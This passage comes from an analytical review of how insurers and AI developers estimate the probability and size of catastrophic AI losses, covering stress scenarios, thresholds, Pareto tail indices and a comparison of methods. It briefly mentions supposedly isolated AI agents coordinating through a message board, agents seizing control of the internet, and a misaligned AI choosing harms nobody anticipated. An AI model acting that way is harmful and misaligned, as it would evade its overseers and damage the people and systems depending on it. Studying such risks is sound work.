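Insurers in the United States already do part of this work, because the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One scenario in the programme's 2024 data request was a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, time, blast size and wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation claims. No such attack had happened in any city when Carpenter and colleagues wrote.

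The request covered the losses from the attack but not its probability. It is therefore a precedent for writing scenarios and estimating their severity, but not for estimating their probability, which is the hardest part of dark speculation to defend.

Severity is also easier to estimate in the Atlanta case. An insurer can look up which of its customers are in the contaminated area. For an AI scenario, it would need to know which customers depend on the same model or the same vulnerable software, and few insurers are likely to have such a list.

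The terrorism programme shows the value of having a public body write the scenarios. A good scenario is useful to every insurer and developer once it is published, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it.

### What could validate the estimates

Dark speculation has no reference calculation at any probability, whereas a shortcut for estimating query risk can be compared with direct Monte Carlo at probabilities large enough to measure. Carpenter and colleagues concede that underwriters can't check their estimates against reality unless the catastrophe happens. They propose running the process to see whether managers and policymakers find it useful, but that wouldn't show whether the estimates are accurate.

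Waiting for events to test the underwriters' estimates would take far too long. Suppose ten independent kinds of catastrophe each have a true rate of one in 1,000 years, and the underwriters estimate one in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% under the true rates and 37% under the underwriters' rates. A quiet decade would be only weak evidence against estimates that are ten times too high.

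Partial checks are possible sooner. Several groups of underwriters could price the same scenario independently. The spread in their prices would give only a minimum for the uncertainty, since they could all be wrong in the same direction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which are common enough to test forecasts of the early steps in a scenario.

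Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, could estimate how many scenarios a list is missing. Suppose one team writes 40 scenarios, another writes 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team has found 40% of the second team's scenarios. If it has also found 40% of all scenarios, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams together have missed about 42. Teams with similar backgrounds will write more of the same scenarios, which makes the combined list look more complete than it is. The method also doesn't show how severe the missing scenarios are.

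If scenario lists were dated, an agency could also check them against later events. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, for example, it could have looked for an earlier scenario in which supposedly isolated agents coordinate through a message board. Finding one would be evidence that the writers had anticipated the right kind of event, but it would not show that the probability assigned to the scenario was accurate.

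Outsiders can check the scenarios only if they are published, but publishing them has risks. Carpenter and colleagues point out that attackers could learn from the scenarios, and that a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions that nobody had imagined or prepared to detect. They suggest keeping some of the speculation private, which would leave outsiders less to check.

### Reporting a loss without a probability

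Srivastava sets a stricter rule. Under the R-BED framework, analysts report VaR or ES only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Otherwise, they report a stressed loss. To calculate it, they describe a severe but plausible scenario, list its assumptions and work out the loss it would cause, without estimating how likely the scenario is.

A stressed loss can show that an organisation is in danger even without an estimate of its probability. A company with 300 million dollars in reserves and insurance could not absorb a 500-million-dollar loss, whether the probability is one in 50 or one in 5,000. Srivastava requires at least one stress scenario for every severe or irreversible consequence, and for any system with authority to act at scale. Until someone has assessed the scenario, the claim that the organisation could withstand it remains unresolved, and a low expected loss can't replace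 the assessment. The organisation can't fully deploy a system while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

The framework does allow analysts to bound the chance that two safeguards both fail. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, the chance that both fail is 2% assuming independence. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to 10%. Srivastava tells analysts to report the range unless they can demonstrate independence.

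The strongest argument for the rule is that a tail figure can easily change when the evidence is thin. Suppose two underwriters agree that a catastrophe would cost 10 billion dollars, but one puts its annual probability at one in 100 and the other at one in 10,000. If this is the only possible loss, the first underwriter's 0.5% VaR is 10 billion dollars and the second's is zero. Readers who saw only one of these figures wouldn't know about the disagreement, which no data can settle. VaR also depends on the whole loss distribution, including scenarios that nobody has written, so a single figure doesn't show the gap that Carpenter and colleagues want to expose.

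But a stressed loss is little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention. If a safeguard costs 1 million dollars a year and would prevent the 500-million-dollar loss, it pays for itself on average when the annual probability of that loss is above one in 500. A company that declines to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard. It could ask its experts only whether the probability is above or below one in 500. They may agree on that even if their estimates differ a hundredfold.

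Choosing scenarios without assigning them probabilities also takes judgement, because someone has to decide which ones are plausible. A company that wants to look resilient can choose a mild scenario.

### Thresholds and the temptation to lower the estimate

Koessler and colleagues give the best case for using probabilities. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a stated harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. With a threshold, a company has to state how much risk it accepts when it releases a model. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit lets the company compare cyber risks with biological ones and spend its safety budget where the risk is greatest.

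The same paper warns that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a biological attack into steps, such as acquiring and releasing the agent, and asking separate assessors about each, which makes it harder for one person to aim for a particular overall estimate. But errors in the same direction multiply. If there are five steps and each assessor's probability is 37% too low, the combined estimate is about a tenth of what it should be.

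A company could also divide a risk into many categories, each below its own limit. Regulators can prevent this by setting stricter limits for narrower categories. The US aerospace industry, for instance, had separate limits of 30 in a million for three dangers of a rocket launch, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Likewise, the limit on the combined risk from a list of AI catastrophes should be stricter if the list is known to be incomplete.

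Even a reliable estimate wouldn't settle whether a risk is acceptable, because safety limits differ. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, an annual probability of one in a million is acceptable, while under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, one in a billion is unacceptable. An AI risk estimated at one in 100 million a year would be acceptable under the British limit but not the Swiss one.

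They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. Developers would use them mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs more safeguards, because abilities are easier to measure than risks. Exceeding a risk threshold could also trigger a report to the board or the regulator. This is compatible with Srivastava's rule. An agency could publish the stressed loss for each scenario with the full range of the underwriters' probabilities, and leave out VaR and ES. That seems the most defensible way to use dark speculation for now, because readers would see the disagreement and could not mistake the result for a measured tail.

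### What the public figures refer to

Some published figures for AI catastrophes are thresholds for counting an event, not estimates of its size. Harvard's Belfer Center studied how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper explains that the study counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage. The researchers took these numbers from definitions in frontier AI laws. An attack that caused 500 billion dollars in damage would fall in the same category as one that caused 2 billion. The definition covers only terrorism, so an accident would not count however much damage it caused.

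In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review. The quoted passages don't include a loss figure, and companies have good legal reasons to describe risks broadly in a prospectus. The warning is therefore better evidence that Anthropic may be unable to buy enough insurance than of how large a catastrophe would be.

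Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI agents acting together could seize control of the internet and might do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, which summarises reporting by Axios. The quotation includes no probability, time period or calculation. Like the 100 billion dollars that Trout and colleagues assumed, the figure could be the starting point for a stress scenario, but someone would first have to specify which systems fail, for how long, and what each day of failure costs.

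Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's idea "far-fetched". It is unclear how much the two men disagree, because if two people both gave an event a 2% chance, one could reasonably warn about it while the other called it far-fetched.

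## One deployment carried through to a loss figure

This section uses an invented deployment that handles 10 million sensitive requests a year. Each has a query risk $p$ of one in a million, so the deployment produces ten harmful outputs a year on average. One harmful output in 100 leads to a loss, so there are on average 0.1 loss events a year, or one a decade.

Each loss is at least a million dollars, and its size follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model for very uneven losses. With $x$ in millions of dollars, the probability that a loss $X$ exceeds $x$ is

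$$P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a lower index makes huge losses more likely. The example uses 1.2, so a loss ten times as large is about 16 times as rare. Half of all losses are below 1.8 million dollars, but one in 1,000 exceeds 316 million.

The mean loss is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ million dollars, or 6 million here, but this formula holds only when the index $\alpha$ is above 1. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite and the average of the observed losses need not settle as more come in, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains.

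### One large loss makes a bad year

VaR and ES depend on the total loss in a year. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) gives an approximation for heavy tails, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of loss events a year:

$$P(\text{annual loss} > x) \approx \lambda\, P(X > x)$$

A very bad year is almost always a year with one huge loss. In this deployment, a single loss of over 100 million dollars is roughly a thousand times as likely as two losses of over 50 million each. *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) states the general principle that, far into a heavy tail, the sum of the losses and the largest single loss have tails of the same order.

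Setting the probability to 0.5% gives the 99.5% VaR, which earlier sections called the 0.5% VaR. In millions of dollars,

$$\mathrm{VaR} \approx \left(\frac{\lambda}{0.005}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \mathrm{ES} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\mathrm{VaR}$$

The VaR is $20^{1/1.2}$, or about 12 million dollars. Pareto losses above any level average six times that level when the index is 1.2, so the ES is about 73 million dollars. The expected annual loss is only 0.6 million dollars. More than 90% of years have no loss, and the worst year in 200 accounts for about 61% of the expected loss.

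The approximation ignores the smaller losses in a bad year, so it becomes less accurate as the event rate approaches one a year. A fuller calculation of the year's total loss raises the VaR from $12.1 million to $12.4 million here, and from $83 million to about $87 million with one event a year. The approximation can be very poor for lighter tails.

Simulating the years would be a slow way to estimate the ES. At an index of 1.2, losses have infinite variance, and the error of a simulated average shrinks only with the sixth root of the number of simulated years. Cutting the error to a tenth would take a million times as many years, compared with 100 times as many if the variance were finite.

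### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Loss events a year | Expected annual loss | 99.5% VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | $0.6 million | $12 million | $73 million |
| $p$ ten times higher | 1 | $6 million | $83 million | $496 million |
| Tail index 1.5 | 0.1 | $0.3 million | $7.4 million | $22 million |
| Tail index 1.05 | 0.1 | $2.1 million | $17 million | $364 million |
| Failed filter, $p$ 100 times higher for 30 days | 0.91 | $5.5 million | $77 million | $460 million |

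The expected loss is proportional to $p$, but VaR and ES grow with $p^{1/\alpha}$. A tenfold error in $p$ therefore changes the VaR by a factor of 6.8 when $\alpha$ is 1.2, and would change it by a factor of almost 13 if $\alpha$ were 0.9.

The extreme value forecasts for misuse were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If $p$ were 50 times higher than estimated, the VaR would be 26 times higher, at about 316 million dollars. If $p$ were 50 times lower, the VaR would be zero, because losses would occur less than once in 200 years.

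The share of harmful outputs that lead to a loss affects the result in the same way as $p$. If the share were 10% instead of 1%, the VaR would be $83 million, and at 0.1% it would be $1.8 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a more structured approach to this kind of estimate. It starts with the risk of a cyberattack without AI, estimates how AI changes each factor, and combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities. It also compares human estimators with language models.

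The failed filter adds 0.82 expected loss events in 30 days, about 90% of the year's total. The resulting VaR of $77 million applies only to a year in which the filter fails. If the filter had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the VaR across all years would be about $20 million. Both figures assume losses occur independently, which they might not if many attackers used the same exploit while the filter was down.

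Lowering the tail index from 1.5 to 1.05 raises the ES more than 16-fold. With the index fixed at 1.2, $p$ would have to rise about 29-fold to raise the ES by as much.

### Published tail indices for cyber losses

The record of AI losses is too short to estimate a tail index, so cyber losses are the nearest substitute. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimated their tail index from two commercial databases. Advisen collects publicly reported cyber incidents, and SAS lists operational losses above $100,000, from which they extracted the cyber cases.

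| Database and cause | Losses used for the tail | Tail index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS, malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| SAS, negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |

Other estimators and cut-offs gave index values from 0.45 to 1.18 for the same data. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) also finds that the choice of estimator strongly affects the index and therefore the premium.

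Most other estimates are also below 1. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) reports infinite-mean tails across industries and incident types in the Advisen data. In malicious data breaches, for example, the mean loss was $25 million and the median about $0.5 million. Chen and Wang cite studies that put the index at 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses.

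The best support for 1.2 comes from complaints to the French police. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) fitted a tail that corresponds to an index of about 1.24. But the largest of the 60,985 losses was about 8 million euros, less than the VaR in the example, so these data provide little evidence about losses of hundreds of millions.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) covers incidents with several victims, which are closer to the accumulation that worries AI insurers. Henderson and colleagues used a language model to find more than 150 such incidents in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. An incident ten times as large was about 5.5 times as rare, which means a tail index of 0.74. They measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available from each year, because insured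 losses don't reveal the full economic loss. The index for dollar losses may be higher, since Eling and colleagues found lighter tails for money than for the number of records exposed. A lognormal distribution, which would make the largest losses rarer, fit the data about as well.

Henderson and colleagues extend their fit to estimate that an incident 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would occur about once every 206 years. They put the loss at up to $200 billion and consider this reassuring, because natural disasters have cost as much. But when they refitted the curve to resampled data, the estimated waiting times had a standard deviation of 621 years.

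Papers also define the index differently, and confusing the definitions can cause large errors. Henderson and colleagues report an exponent of 1.74 for the probability density, which is one higher than the tail index. An analyst who used 1.74 as the index in the example would get an ES of $13 million, while the correct value of 0.74 makes the ES infinite. The French study reports the inverse of the index, so its 0.81 can be mistaken for an infinite-mean tail when the mean is actually finite.

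The value 1.2 is at the optimistic end of the published estimates, and 1.5 is above all of them, although it lies within the widest interval. A range of 0.6 to 1.2 would fit the cyber evidence better than the example's 1.05 to 1.5. That evidence is weak, however. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses* objects that nobody can ensure the quality or completeness of the public databases behind many of these estimates. Malavasi and colleagues could use only 3,792 of the 132,126 events in their database, mostly because the others had no recorded loss. AI losses might also have a different tail from cyber losses.

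### When the answer depends on a cap

No real loss can be infinite, so when the tail index is below 1, an analyst can cap each loss at some maximum. The table shows the results for two caps, with the rate still at 0.1 loss events a year.

| Tail index | 99.5% VaR | ES, losses capped at $10 billion | ES, losses capped at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $7.4 million | $22 million | $22 million |
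| 1.2 | $12 million | $57 million | $67 million |
| 1.05 | $17 million | $112 million | $164 million |
| 0.9 | $28 million | $251 million | $545 million |
| 0.74 | $57 million | $680 million | $2.6 billion |

At an index of 0.74, raising the cap from $10 billion to $1 trillion nearly quadruples the ES. Data on ordinary losses cannot show which cap is right. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results.

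The problem starts before the mean becomes infinite. Without a cap, the ES at an index of 1.05 was $364 million. More than half of that comes from the part of losses above $1 trillion, so the figure is of little use for a company that would be bankrupt long before its losses got that high.

An insurer can set the cap by contract. According to the French study, reinsurers offer only limited cover for risks with an index of 1 or below. The cap makes the insurer's expected loss finite but leaves any loss above it with the customer or the public.

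### Why better sampling doesn't settle the loss

A developer could reduce the error in $p$ to 10% by taking 100 million direct samples, or perhaps far fewer with a good proposal model. If the index were known to be 1.2, this would reduce the error in the VaR to about 8%. But the ES could still be $22 million or $364 million, depending on the index, because sampling a model's outputs doesn't measure the size of the losses.

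Estimating the index requires records of large losses. The usual estimator, the Hill estimator, has a standard error of about $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of losses in the tail. Estimating an index of 1.2 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 550 losses. The invented deployment has one loss a decade, so it would need about 5,500 years of records. A thousand similar deployments that pooled their records could collect 550 losses in five or six years, if their losses were independent and the distribution stayed the same.

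### The eight cases compared

The tables list the example alongside eight methods from the earlier sections. The first four estimate how often a model produces an output, and the other four estimate losses.

| Case | Quantity estimated | Access needed | Reference calculation | Rarest level checked | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Highest query risk in a deployment | Token probabilities or many answers | All requests in a simulated deployment | Worst of 90,000 requests | Test requests resemble real ones, and the tail is straight |
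| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Query risk of one request | Model weights | 10,000 direct samples per request | About 1 in 10,000 | The proposal model produces every main kind of harm |
| QLD (Wu and Hilton) | Probability of one token | Activations and output weights | 4.3 billion inputs | 1 in a billion | Two parts of the activation are independent |
| Splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Probability of one token | Activations and output weights | 4.3 billion inputs | 1 in a billion | The prior fits extreme activations |
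| Fleet simulation (Nagaraj and Lee) | Losses of agents that share a model | Failure rates and loss sizes | None from real losses | None | The copula describes how failures coincide |
| Trace pricing (Xu and colleagues) | Insured loss per episode | Action logs and customers' assets | Simulated losses from similar rules | None from real losses | The rules give the right probabilities and severities |
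| Insurer surrogate (Andrès and colleagues) | Result of one economic scenario | A full loss model | 10,000 full runs | Average only | New scenarios resemble the fitted ones |
| Dark speculation (Carpenter and colleagues) | Expected loss from imagined catastrophes | Scenario writers and underwriters | None | None | Underwriters discount exaggeration correctly |

The checks that reach the rarest events are for the probability of a single token, the quantity furthest from a financial loss. The methods that estimate losses have no measured accuracy in the tail. The example's $p$ of one in a million is rarer than the importance-sampling comparison could confirm. The ES depends heavily on the tail index, but none of the eight methods estimates that index from recorded losses.

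The choice of method also depends on access to the model. An outside tester who can only send requests could use only one of the four methods for outputs, the extreme value forecast. An insurer could use any of the four loss methods without seeing the model's weights, but would have to get the failure rates from someone who had tested the system.

The second table lists what an analyst would have to redo after each kind of change. For the surrogate, it assumes a version built for AI agents.

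| Case | New model | New safeguard | New users | New definition of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value forecast | All query risks | All query risks | Test set and query risks | Scores for the test set |
| Importance sampling | Proposal model and samples | Samples, or only verdicts if the safeguard is an output filter | Samples for new requests | Verdicts, and perhaps the proposal model |
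| QLD | Recorded activations | A separate estimate for any outside filter | Inputs and activations | Recombination for the new token |
| Splitting | Activations, prior and run | A separate estimate for any outside filter | Inputs, activations, prior and run | Run for the new token |
| Fleet simulation | Failure rates and dependence | Failure rates and recovery | Attack rates and loss sizes | Event rates and loss sizes |
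| Trace pricing | Traces | Traces | Assets, and traces if usage differs | Rules and scores |
| Surrogate for AI agents | Full runs and fit | Full runs and fit | Scenarios, if the fit still covers them | Costs and fit |
| Dark speculation | Scenarios and prices | Prices | Prices | Scenarios and prices |

A new model requires the most new work in almost every row. A new definition of harm can require much less if the developer kept the original answers and logs and can judge them again. Importance sampling is a partial exception, because its proposal model may miss the newly included answers. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with weighted ensemble sampling, which copies promising partial answers and adjusts their weights. They report that the same samples can give unbiased estimates after the definition changes.

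Data on loss sizes may stay useful longer than an estimate of $p$. Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious cyber incidents grew exponentially over two decades, but found no significant change in the severity of the losses. If AI losses behave similarly, a developer could re-estimate $p$ for each release and use the same severity data across several releases, unless a new version could cause a kind of loss that earlier versions couldn't.
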